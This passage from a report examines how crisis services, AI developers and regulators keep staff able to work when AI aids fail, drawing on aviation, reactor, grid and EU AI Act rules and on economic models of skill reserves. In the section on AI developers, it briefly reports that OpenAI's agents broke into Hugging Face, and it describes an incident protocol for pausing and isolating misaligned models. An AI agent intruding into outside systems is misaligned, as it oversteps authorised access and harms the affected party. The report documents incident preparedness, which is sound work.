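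AI can also let less experienced people do the work. Datadog (2026), which sells monitoring software, advertised a talk about how the games company Riot Games used AI to give junior engineers knowledge they previously got by paging a senior colleague. The share of incidents the junior engineers resolved without escalation nearly tripled. If the AI went down, many of those incidents would presumably go back to the senior engineers, perhaps several at once, so the firm's fallback depends on how many it still has on call.

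Practitioners in a discussion reported by InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) worry, as Bainbridge did, that engineers will get too little practice once AI handles routine failures. They recommend game days, simulations and regular exercises.

Whether engineers will really get less practice depends partly on how much software they produce. The discussion treats the number of incidents as the number of changes to the software multiplied by the chance that a change causes a failure. Adding the share that AI resolves gives

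incidents left for people = changes × chance of failure × (1 − share resolved by AI)

Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If the number of software changes also rose eightfold, each change was as risky as before, and AI resolved 90% of the failures, people would still handle 80% as many incidents as before (8 × 0.1 = 0.8). They would get almost as much practice, but beginners would have few easy cases to learn on.

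Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Claude running, has the same worry. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk to engineers in London, he said that since January he has asked Claude about a problem before opening his monitoring screens. His reason was what happened on New Year's Eve, when he asked it about a burst of server errors. Claude traced them to about 200 accounts that were all sending exactly 22 images. It then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them dormant, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said that on his own he would have reported a software bug and looked no further.

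Palcuie also described a mistake that Claude keeps making. Claude's servers save their calculations for a conversation so they don't have to repeat them for each new word. When the servers lose these calculations, they have to redo them, and the number of requests on Palcuie's graphs roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude attributes this to a surge in demand, which would call for more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He recognises the pattern from earlier outages, but he thinks a new colleague would believe Claude at once.

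Palcuie fears that junior engineers will no longer train on the easier incidents. They may therefore not get the experience that protects him, and he does not claim to have a solution.

When Claude goes down completely, his team has to repair it without Claude's help. He admits this happens more often than anyone would like, so the engineers get some unplanned practice at working unaided. But they practise under pressure, on whatever happens to break, and nobody has reported how well they do. Partial failures, such as the one on New Year's Eve, don't provide this practice because Claude can still help. The talk describes no drill in which engineers deliberately work without the AI.

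### Preparation at AI developers

AI developers also have to respond to emergencies caused by their own models. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company described how it was centralising its incident response. The agents' behaviour had not fitted neatly into OpenAI's usual categories of safety and security incidents, and responding to it could require several specialist teams.

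OpenAI is adding a protocol to its response plan to cover misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The protocol will define how serious a sign must be before staff escalate it, how the report reaches the right people, and which teams must take part. It will also specify who may pause a model's activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a return to normal. A duty officer needs authority to make much the same decisions when she takes an AI aid out of use.

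OpenAI's section on incident response doesn't mention rehearsals. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommended that developers establish clear escalation protocols, hold regular training exercises to make sure the protocols work, and prepare ways to contain a model quickly. OpenAI's plan meets the first recommendation on paper. An exercise could show whether an engineer paged at three in the morning would apply the new rules correctly.

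According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), China's emergency guidelines for generative AI services, updated in September 2025, call on providers to prepare before an emergency and assess their own response afterwards.

Government and technology firms have held at least one joint exercise. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA brought more than 50 experts to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, to talk through a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that the exercise lasted four hours and that OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon and Palantir also took part. CISA did not disclose the scenario. The main benefit seems to have been that officials and companies learned whom to contact in an incident. Because participants only discussed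 the attack, the exercise could not show whether anyone could investigate one without an AI tool.

No AI developer seems to have published evidence that its incident responders practise without AI tools. Some may practise this way without publishing it, since companies have good reasons to keep the details of security exercises private. But a hospital or county cannot assume that its supplier's engineers could repair an AI service quickly if their own AI assistant failed at the same time.

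### How the sectors compare

The comparison below rests on few cases, with Yongin Severance representing hospitals and London representing dispatch centres. Both may prepare better than average, since they were willing to publish their results.

| Sector | Frequency | Surprise | Realism | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One exercise in 2023 and one in 2024 at Yongin | Low, since staff prepared for it | Simulated patients, few of them | Completion, accuracy and time, without a normal day to compare |
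| Dispatch centres | Two or three test outages a year in London in 2014 and 2015 | Low, since managers plan the outage | High, with real calls | Delays and diverted calls in April 2017, and spot checks of forms |
| Technology firms | Guidance says "regular" or "periodic", with no published counts | Can be high | Can be high, on working systems | An observer watches, but firms rarely publish results |
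| AI developers | One known joint exercise, in 2024 | Undisclosed | A discussion | Nothing published |

Rehearsals are hard to make both surprising and realistic when lives depend on the system. London can practise on real calls because managers choose a quiet night, warn the staff and can stop if something goes wrong. Hospitals also often schedule their outages for quiet hours. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes an announced 90-minute outage at night. Night staff may therefore become good at working on paper while the day shift never tries it.

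Exercises with simulated patients or recorded calls can include surprises, but the Yongin exercise had none. The next one could start with the same seven patients, then remove the messaging system without warning and add forty more patients. A centre that wants both realism and surprise probably needs planned outages on real calls, spread across all shifts, and unannounced failures on recorded ones.

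Measurement would be the easiest part to improve. Yongin already records how long each patient takes, so it could run the same seven cases with the normal system on and compare the times. Half the staff should do the cases without the system first, because people get faster at cases they have seen before.

Most of this is simpler when the system being switched off is an AI aid. Switching off an automatic ranking of calls removes only a suggestion, whereas switching off patient records or dispatch software removes information that people need and leaves paper forms to be typed in afterwards. On a quiet night, a supervisor could hide the ranking for half an hour, watch dispatchers rank real calls themselves, and turn it back on within seconds if the queue grew.

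## What practice and training do regulators require?

Regulators set a minimum amount of practice for reactor operators and airline pilots, but a dispatch supervisor who hides the software's ranking for half an hour so staff can practise without it does so by choice. The rules for operators and pilots go back decades and concern older kinds of automation. Newer rules on AI require competent staff but don't set any amount of practice.

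### Shifts in a reactor control room

A licensed operator at a US nuclear power plant must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) every quarter, according to *Licenses* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A full-time operator meets this minimum within two weeks, so it probably matters most for licence holders who spend their time on other work, such as managers and instructors.

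Before returning to her post, someone who falls short must work 40 hours under a qualified operator's direction in the position she will fill, tour the whole plant and take part in the required shift handovers. The plant must then certify that her qualifications are current. The tour and handovers address not knowing the plant's current state as well as faded skill, much as the operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process.

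Counting shifts shows little about what operators did during them. A quiet week under automatic control counts as much as a week with a difficult start-up. Two further requirements partly make up for this. Every operator must take an annual operating test, performing a broad sample of the job's tasks, and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years.

The training must also cover a list of 27 events, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise the first 12 every year, including starting the reactor, controlling the steam generators or their water supply manually, and coping with a loss of coolant or electrical power. They practise the rest every two years, including a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the chain reaction. Operators can do most of this practice on a simulator that closely resembles their own control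 room.

Of all the rules described here, these come closest to covering the whole problem because they combine regular work, rehearsed failures and a test, but they have gaps. The regulator can instead approve a programme based on a systematic analysis of the job, and such a programme need not follow the list. Senior operators get credit for directing a manoeuvre that a colleague performs. If a plant introduced an AI aid for diagnosing faults, these two sections of the rules would not require it to switch the aid off for the annual test.

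### Three landings in ninety days

An airline pilot may fly passengers only if she has made three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft within the past 90 days. The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* sets out this rule and lets her use an approved simulator. If she lets the period lapse, she must make three more while a check pilot observes. One of those take-offs must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use. The check pilot can ask for more before approving her.

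The airline rule counts manoeuvres but does not require the pilot to fly them by hand. A parallel rule for captains at smaller operators, in eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, counts only take-offs and landings that the pilot made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The airline rule also leaves out the navigation and planning in between, although simulator studies suggest that pilots lose those thinking skills sooner than their hand-flying skills.

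Until now, take-offs have nearly always involved some manual flying, because the FAA restricts autopilot use close to the ground. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports on proposed conditions for a system that could change this, which its maker bills as the first of its kind for commercial passenger jets. The FAA might decide that automated take-offs don't count towards the take-offs it requires of pilots. But if it left that requirement unchanged, pilots could perhaps meet it with less manual flying than they do today. A dispatch centre that counted calls handled would have the same problem, because its staff would still be answering calls long after software had taken over ranking them.

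### The advice to fly by hand, and the audit

An analysis of flight data, incidents and accidents found an increase in manual flying errors. In response, the FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged, but did not require, airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to stress manual flying in training.

Three years later, auditors from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, to find out what effect the advice had had. Their report, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), concluded that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually and had not checked whether its alert had led to more manual flying. Senior FAA officials estimated that automation was on for 90% of flight time, but no industry-wide analysis could confirm the figure.

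The airlines mostly didn't know either:

- Only two of the nine analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.
- None of their initial simulator programmes stated how long pilots had to train on manual flying.
- Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

One of those two airlines told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, which is similar to the FAA's own advice. But the airline's senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. An agency that tells dispatchers to practise "when it's quiet" may likewise give them little or no chance to practise.

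Tests could miss the problem too. A pilot authorised to carry out evaluations for the FAA said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded, so the grade partly reflects the autopilot's performance. Asking the pilots would not have helped much. In a study of 30 experienced airline pilots cited by the auditors, 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet the group's average scores for manual manoeuvres fell below the FAA's standard.

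The auditors also looked at how airlines teach pilots to monitor the automation, which is similar to a dispatcher noticing a wrong priority. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess it, except by listening for pilots to say aloud what they notice or do. Industry experts suggested measuring whether a pilot detects a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the flight path. Planting faults in dispatch software would test much the same ability in dispatchers.

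The auditors recommended that the FAA set measures of pilots' monitoring that airlines could use in training, and standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA rejected measures as a basis for training and offered to define pilots' monitoring duties instead. It accepted the second recommendation, citing manual exercises in a 2013 training rule. The auditors replied that the FAA had not said how it knew those exercises would be enough, and they left both recommendations open.

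### What has changed in aviation since

Required training has changed most. Airlines had until 2019 to add the exercises in the 2013 rule, which include flying a departure and an arrival manually, coping with unreliable airspeed readings, and recovering from a stall or a bounced landing. Some of the pressure also came from manufacturers. The auditors mention a training plan that Airbus announced in 2014 for its A350, in which pilots fly manually in the first simulator session and learn the automation afterwards. A crisis service would follow the same order if it taught recruits to rank calls themselves before switching on the software.

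A second alert, FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), recommended that pilots fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least occasionally. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document, holds every pilot responsible for being able to fly the aircraft manually wherever it needs to go. It warns that many required manual exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. It therefore advises airlines to add unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach flown from 20 miles out without automatic thrust, guidance cues on the display or help from controllers. This advice fits Landman's finding that pilots who had practised on varied failures did far better in a new emergency. The guidance also advises airlines to have a policy for regaining manual skill after an absence.

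None of this guidance is binding. It suggests that airlines use flight data, surveys and test results to check that their policies work, but does not require them to tell the FAA how often their pilots fly manually. Some airlines may now be able to answer the auditors' question while the FAA still cannot.

Congress has also set requirements for training. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes a law that requires the FAA and manufacturers to work with foreign partners on pilot training standards and assess the effects of new automation. The U.S. Code's *Title 49 Transportation* also requires the agency to address manual flying skills internationally "to discourage over reliance on automation". These provisions instruct the regulator but leave others to decide how much practice is needed.

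### The argument over quotas

The FAA advises airlines against setting a quota for manual flying. Its 2017 alert gives "at least 10 hours a month" as an example of what to avoid unless scientific evidence supports it, and its 2022 guidance repeats the point. The FAA says captains should decide case by case when to fly manually, considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day and how tired the crew is.

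Three landings in 90 days is also a quota, and the text of that rule gives no evidence for either number. The reactor rule doesn't explain its seven shifts either. Research on skill decay cannot yet supply better numbers.

The FAA's caution makes most sense for practice on live operations. A pilot who is two hours short of a monthly quota might fly by hand in weather that calls for the autopilot. A dispatcher with a quota of unaided hours might switch off the ranking on New Year's Eve. Practice on a simulator or on recorded calls doesn't carry this danger, so a quota there does little harm beyond taking up staff time, even if the number is partly a guess.

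### Rebuilding a power grid

Grid operators have to prepare to restart the network after a widespread blackout, which most of them will never see. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the standards. Its standard EOP-005-3 requires transmission operators to give their control-room staff restoration training every year. Field crews with unusual tasks in the restoration plan must get at least two hours of training every two years. Under EOP-006-3, each regional coordinator must hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year and ask every transmission operator in its plan to join at least one every two years.

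EOP-008-2 requires something closer to a downtime drill. Once a year, a control centre must simulate the loss of its main control room, time the change to its backup and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. Neither the reactor rule nor the pilot rule requires a measurement like the changeover time.

The time requirement applies to the centre rather than to each operator, however, so an operator who watched a colleague do the difficult part has still taken part. The backup must also give staff tools for monitoring the grid, so the test shows whether they can switch to other software but not how they would manage without any.

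### What the EU asks of people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these uses, which include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching or prioritizing police, firefighters or ambulances, and triaging emergency patients. So software that ranks emergency calls would normally be high-risk in the EU. A chatbot that drafts evacuation alerts doesn't obviously fall under any of these headings, although its mistakes could be just as serious.

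Two articles of the Act matter most for training. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret a system's output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

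Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. In the Berlin experiments, telling students that the aid could fail protected them far less than letting them see it fail. Showing dispatch staff a slide about automation bias every year might therefore achieve very little. Article 14 could do more by influencing how the tools are designed, for example if it led suppliers to put the caller's words beside each suggested priority.

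The duty to provide competent overseers is stronger, but Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how organisations should maintain that competence once AI does the routine work. It also does not specify how anyone should verify that competence for a period when the AI is unavailable. Suppose a dispatcher completes a good course in 2028 and then accepts the software's ranking for three years. She was competent when the centre appointed her, but the article gives the centre no particular way to determine whether she still is in 2031.

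A regulator could read Article 26 more strictly. Staff who can no longer rank calls themselves arguably lack the competence to overrule a ranking, even if they are certified, so the centre would have to give them refresher training. The wording seems to allow this reading, but centres would have to guess how much practice is enough, and inspectors would have no set amount to enforce.

### Later deadlines and a softer literacy duty

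The EU amended the Act before most of its high-risk rules had begun to apply. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A dispatch centre that buys ranking software before December 2027 can use it without naming a competent overseer until the Annex III duties start.

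Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The standards might eventually fill part of the gap. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that they will set out how suppliers can comply, and that a system that follows them will be presumed to meet the Act's requirements. But standards written for suppliers may not cover keeping dispatchers in practice, which is the employer's job.

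A separate AI literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers all kinds of AI, including the chatbot. Suppliers and deployers originally had to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who operate AI for them, but now they must only take measures to support the development of that literacy. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) takes this to mean that organisations should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify anyone's competence. The Article 26 duty still applies to high-risk systems.

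The old wording at least named a result, though it didn't define it. Under the new wording, an employer could probably comply with an afternoon's general course, and there is little research evidence so far that such a course makes people better at catching wrong answers. This may be the only training duty in the Act that applies when an emergency manager uses a chatbot to draft alerts.

### Official guidance in the United States

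Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to ensure that people operating AI it classes as high-impact have adequate training and assessment. Agencies must also provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm. A fail-safe could be as simple as a rule that staff handle calls in the order they arrived if the AI stops ranking them. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so a county dispatch centre can borrow from it but doesn't have to follow it.

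In December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber security centre, with partners in several other countries, published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends keeping people responsible for safety decisions and planning for the AI's failure. It also recognises that staff who depend on AI can lose skills they need when it stops working. Bainbridge described this kind of skill loss in industrial plants in 1983. Unlike the reactor rule, the advice is voluntary and sets no minimum amount of practice.

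### Borrowing from the older rules

A regulator or a cautious dispatch centre could adapt the older rules fairly directly. The versions below are suggestions, and nobody has tested them.

| Existing rule | A version for software that ranks calls | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators work a minimum number of shifts each quarter | Dispatchers rank calls unaided for a minimum number of hours each quarter | Quiet hours count as much as busy ones |
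| Operators who lapse work 40 supervised hours | Dispatchers who lapse rank calls beside a practised colleague | No practised colleague is left |
| Operators pass a yearly operating test | Dispatchers rank recorded calls each year with the software hidden | The centre reuses calls that staff remember |
| Operators rehearse listed failures | Dispatchers meet an outage, a wrong priority and a missed call each year | Nobody updates the list when the software changes |
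| Grid control centres time the move to a backup | The centre times its change to cards and paper | The centre is fast, but some of its staff only watched |

Reactors and airlines are easier to regulate in this way because they have licensed staff, realistic simulators and large training departments. Many emergency offices have one employee and no simulator. A detailed rule could lead such an office to give up a useful tool because it cannot provide the required practice. For small offices, the yearly test on a few recorded or invented cases is probably the most realistic item in the table.

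A regulator would also have trouble defending any particular number of hours of unaided practice. It could start by requiring centres to record how often each person works without the AI tools. Centres could do this with little effort, since the software can log when it is switched off and who is on duty. After a few years, the records would show whether people with more practice do better in the yearly test.

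## How much unaided skill should an organisation keep, and how can it measure it?

A dispatch centre that records how often each person works without the AI aid still has to decide how much unaided skill it needs. The amount depends on what else could protect the public while the aid is down, and some tasks may require none.

### The case for a practised reserve

A practised reserve is enough people with enough current skill to do the job without AI tools. The main argument for keeping one is that an outage can begin at any moment, and staff can't be retrained in time to help the people who call that day.

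A skill that an organisation has dropped can take years to restore. The US Navy ended all training in celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the stars, in 2006, but reversed that decision because of the growing threat of cyberattacks. An instructor at the Naval Academy told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that "there's no backup." Training for ship navigators returned in 2011, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, but four years later officials were still rebuilding the programme for enlisted sailors. The Navy could take its time because it was still only preparing for an attack.

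The alternatives to a reserve can also fail, as they did in British air traffic control on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how the software that processed airlines' flight plans, which was conventional rather than AI, failed. A plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris contained the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Deauville in France has the same code, and the software mistook it for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. The flight therefore appeared to leave the UK before entering it. Within about 20 seconds, the software had shut itself down to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers, and the backup system had read the same plan and shut down too.

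Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy hour, so air traffic managers restricted departures. The review found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

Either side of the argument could cite this case. The second tool was useless because it had the same fault as the first. Reduced service kept aircraft safe, at great expense. More practice would hardly have helped, because staff had only seven terminals and entered about nine plans an hour on each. At that speed, entering 800 plans an hour would take about 90 terminals.

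### The case for letting some skills go

Unaided practice takes time from other work, and crisis services have little to spare. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that people can stop learning obsolete techniques without serious loss. On this view, an organisation has to maintain human ability when three conditions are met: the AI affects something important, others treat its output as evidence of human judgement, and the people affected need a way to question or change the result. All three conditions apply to ranking emergency calls, but none applies to formatting the shift report.

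This is a reasonable way to sort tasks, but it doesn't consider whether the tool will always be available. Staff may still need a skill that seems obsolete, as the Navy found after it had considered the sextant obsolete.

Tools do not always weaken the skills they assist. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effects on human ability, cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. It also reports objections to the Polish colonoscopy study, including that two other measures of what the doctors found did not fall significantly. But the review treats the question as open, because a calculator leaves the user to work out the problem, while a language model can work it out for them.

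People may also add little while a strong AI tool is working. In a trial described in the review, doctors using GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone. If this is typical, an organisation gains little on ordinary days from having skilled people check the AI. The trial doesn't show how useful those people would be when the AI is down.

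A poor reserve of unaided skill may be worse than none, because managers who believe that staff can take over may not arrange another backup. Nobody then discovers the mistake until the AI tool fails.

### Which crises allow which answer

Gan and Gan list several alternatives to a human reserve: a second source of checking, a delay, a suspended service or expertise from outside. Their test is what protection would actually be available in time. Applied to crisis work, it gives roughly these answers:

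| Answer | Where it can work | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Practised staff | Decisions due within minutes, such as ranking emergency calls | More work than people can do by hand, such as 800 flight plans an hour |
| A second tool | Analysis of data the team still has, such as the log of a cyberattack | Both tools depend on the same network, supplier or faulty data |
| Outside help | A local failure, such as one county losing its alert-writing tool | A regional storm or New Year's Eve, when the neighbours are busy too |
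| Postponed decisions | Work that can wait a day, such as sorting photographs of damaged houses for repair grants | A rising river or a patient who isn't breathing |
| Reduced service | Demand that the organisation controls, such as flight departures or planned operations | Demand that it can't turn off, such as emergency calls |

Most organisations will need to keep more unaided skill for some tasks than for others. The duty officer in the flooded county could wait until the next day for the software's damage maps and have a neighbouring county draft her routine press releases, but she still has to be able to write an evacuation alert herself. The skill needed also depends on how much warning a team would have before losing a tool. If a supplier gives six months' notice that it is withdrawing a product, the team has time to retrain or buy something else.

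An agency should test any alternative to unaided practice before cutting that practice. For example, a neighbouring agency's promise to help may be unreliable if nobody has tested it with a call in the middle of the night.

### Why a better tool can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan built an economic model of how organisations choose how much skill to keep. In the model, an organisation has to catch a certain kind of error, using signs that anyone could notice, the skill of trained staff, and an automated checker. In each period, some skill fades, and the organisation decides how much routine work to leave to people for practice and how much extra training to buy. Both cost money. The organisation chooses the combination with the lowest total cost, including the harm from errors it misses.

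If the organisation then gets a better checker, skilled people have fewer errors left to catch, so an hour of practice prevents less harm on an ordinary day. That hour would still be valuable in an outage, but outages are less common than ordinary days, so the organisation cuts practice. The cut isn't careless, because the organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm.

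Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checker:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when an outage starts | Caught 5 periods later | Caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

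The organisation with the best checker catches nearly all errors while the checker works and about a fifth of them when it fails. People with no training for the task would catch about an eighth. The gap then narrows because all three organisations start rebuilding their skills at once.

These are simulated outcomes, and nobody has observed them in a real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the numbers behind them for illustration. The results depend on these assumptions in particular:

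- Staff lose 15% of their skill in each period unless practice or training replaces it.
- The checker is down 20% of the time, mostly in long outages.
- New training takes effect in the next period.
- Human skill and the checker provide separate evidence, which adds up.
- Errors are as common during an outage as at other times.
- Everyone knows when the checker has failed.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for crisis staff. A storm that disables the aid will probably also make calls harder to rank, and a team can't start a training course during a flood. The last assumption fails when the aid fails silently. The assumption about separate evidence matters most for the central result. If an aid makes expertise more useful, for instance because only an expert can interpret its output, the organisation could have reason to keep more skill as the aid improves.

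Over a long simulated history that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the least informative checker misses 15.0%. During outages alone, the organisation with the best checker does worse, missing 41.3% compared with 23.0%. An organisation that cares only about the average would still choose the best checker, but a dispatch centre might not, because the extra deaths would all fall on days when the software was down.

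Such a centre could set a minimum, for example that staff must always be able to catch half of the errors unaided. Gan and Gan calculated how much this would add to the total cost per period for three organisations that start with the same skill. It adds nothing with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already keep enough skill. With the best checker it adds 0.106 to a cost of 0.701, or about 15%. The new total of 0.807 is still well below the 1.203 and 1.835 for the other two organisations. If these numbers are roughly right, an agency should buy the better aid and spend part of the saving on practice.

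An organisation that does not bear all the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. A software supplier whose customers suffer most of the damage might be in this position. Insurance could in principle correct the incentive, but *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a related economic model, concludes that insurance helps identify organisations that have kept their skills only if insurers inspect how people practise.

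The pattern of outages also affects the incentive to train. Gan and Gan compared two checkers that were each down 20% of the time, one at random and the other in long spells. Compared with random outages, long ones made the first bit of training worth about a fifth less while the checker worked and nearly 80% more once it had failed. An organisation facing long outages therefore has the strongest incentive to train after the checker fails, which is too late for the first decisions made without it. A supplier's promise of "80% availability" would not show which pattern to expect.

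### Staff who can leave with their skills

The Gans model treats skill as a single stock that belongs to the organisation, but a trained dispatcher can take a job in the next county. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models two firms that compete for workers.

The firms' workers are less productive than the AI when it is working, so involving them lowers output now but builds skill that the firm will need if the AI later fails. A firm whose workers cannot leave gives the most training to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise least as they improve. It stops training them once they are good enough to take over from the AI, because further skill would cost more in wages than it returned.

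When workers can leave, firms also use training to attract them. Singh and colleagues assume that two firms pay standard wages, so they compete by offering jobs that build valuable skills. Workers who are already nearly as good as the AI gain the most from extra skill, which gives a firm a reason to train them and can shift its attention away from the weakest workers.

Firms may also train less if workers care little about what a job will teach them, because training then attracts few recruits and the firm loses part of the skill it pays for. In one example, one of two identical firms ends up training fully and earning 7.465 per worker, while the other trains nobody, hires from the same pool afterwards and earns 7.732.

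This is a two-period model with no data from real firms, and a public agency doesn't choose its training to maximise profit. But many agencies have fixed pay scales, and a small dispatch centre may well train people who then leave for jobs in a city. If so, neighbouring centres could share the cost of unaided training, since they recruit from the same pool of people. The model also assumes that workers don't affect each other's output, whereas a weak dispatcher can pass a difficult call to a strong one, so a centre should not conclude from the model that only its weakest dispatchers need training.

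The two models also differ on how a better aid affects skill and training. In Gan and Gan's model, people help to catch errors even while the checker works, so a more accurate checker reduces the value of their skill. In Singh and colleagues' model, if workers cannot change jobs, the AI's quality when it works does not affect how much the firm trains them, but the firm trains them less as the AI becomes less likely to fail. If workers can leave, a more capable AI increases training, while a more reliable one can increase or reduce it. An agency should therefore ask how often a new aid will be unavailable as well as how accurate it is.

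### How large the reserve has to be

Skill that is just sufficient when an outage begins may not last until help arrives. Gan and Gan give a simple formula for the skill an organisation needs at the start:

starting skill = required skill / (share that survives each period)^(L − 1)

Here L is the number of periods before new training takes effect. Suppose the team needs a skill of 1, loses 10% in each period, and has to wait four periods for training that begins with the outage. It must cover the decision it faces now and those in the next three periods. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it is below the requirement from the second decision onwards. It needs to start at

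1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

and will then decline to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.

The loss rate and the delay make a large difference. The team would need 1.95 with a loss of 20% per period, and 2.09 with a loss of 10% and a delay of eight periods. People who leave increase the loss, and trainees who will qualify during the outage reduce the reserve the team needs.

This calculation doesn't matter for an outage of a few hours, because skill doesn't fade noticeably in that time. During a long outage, dispatchers rank calls by hand all day and probably get better at it, which also reduces the skill they need at the start. The calculation matters more for rare tasks, such as writing evacuation alerts, which staff may not get to practise even in a month without the aid. An agency can also use it to plan refreshers. If the next refresher is four months away and staff lose 10% of their remaining skill each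 month, they should finish the current one with about 52% more skill than they need.

### Measuring skill with two rates

To use the formula, an agency needs a measure of skill. Psychologists record two rates. In a test of ranking calls, the hit rate is the share of life-threatening calls that a dispatcher recognises, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other calls that she wrongly treats as life-threatening. Both are needed because measuring only the share of errors that people catch would give a perfect score to someone who treats every call as life-threatening.

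Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. Any spreadsheet can calculate z. A d′ of 0 means the dispatcher cannot tell the two kinds of call apart, and a higher value means she can tell them apart better.

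In Gan and Gan's example, people catch 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.05) = 0 + 1.645 = 1.645

To catch 90% with the same false-alarm rate, they would need

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.926 (the last digit differs because of rounding)

Suppose another dispatcher catches 80% of life-threatening calls but has a false-alarm rate of 30%. Her d′ is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366, lower than the first dispatcher's 1.645. She catches more life-threatening calls because she raises the alarm more readily, although she is worse at telling them apart from other calls.

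The reserve formula measures skill as the square of d′ minus the square of the d′ that untrained people achieve. Gan and Gan set the squared value for untrained people at 0.25. Catching 50% therefore takes 1.645² − 0.25 = 2.46 units of skill, and catching 90% takes 2.926² − 0.25 = 8.31, or 3.4 times as much. Training hours may not rise by the same factor, because nobody knows how many hours it takes to gain a unit of skill in a dispatch centre.

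In this example, a team that must always catch at least 50% of the life-threatening calls over four periods needs to start with 2.46 × 1.372 = 3.37. Adding back the baseline and taking the square root gives a d′ of about 1.90, which corresponds to catching 60% of the calls, a safety margin of ten percentage points.

### Accepting more false alarms

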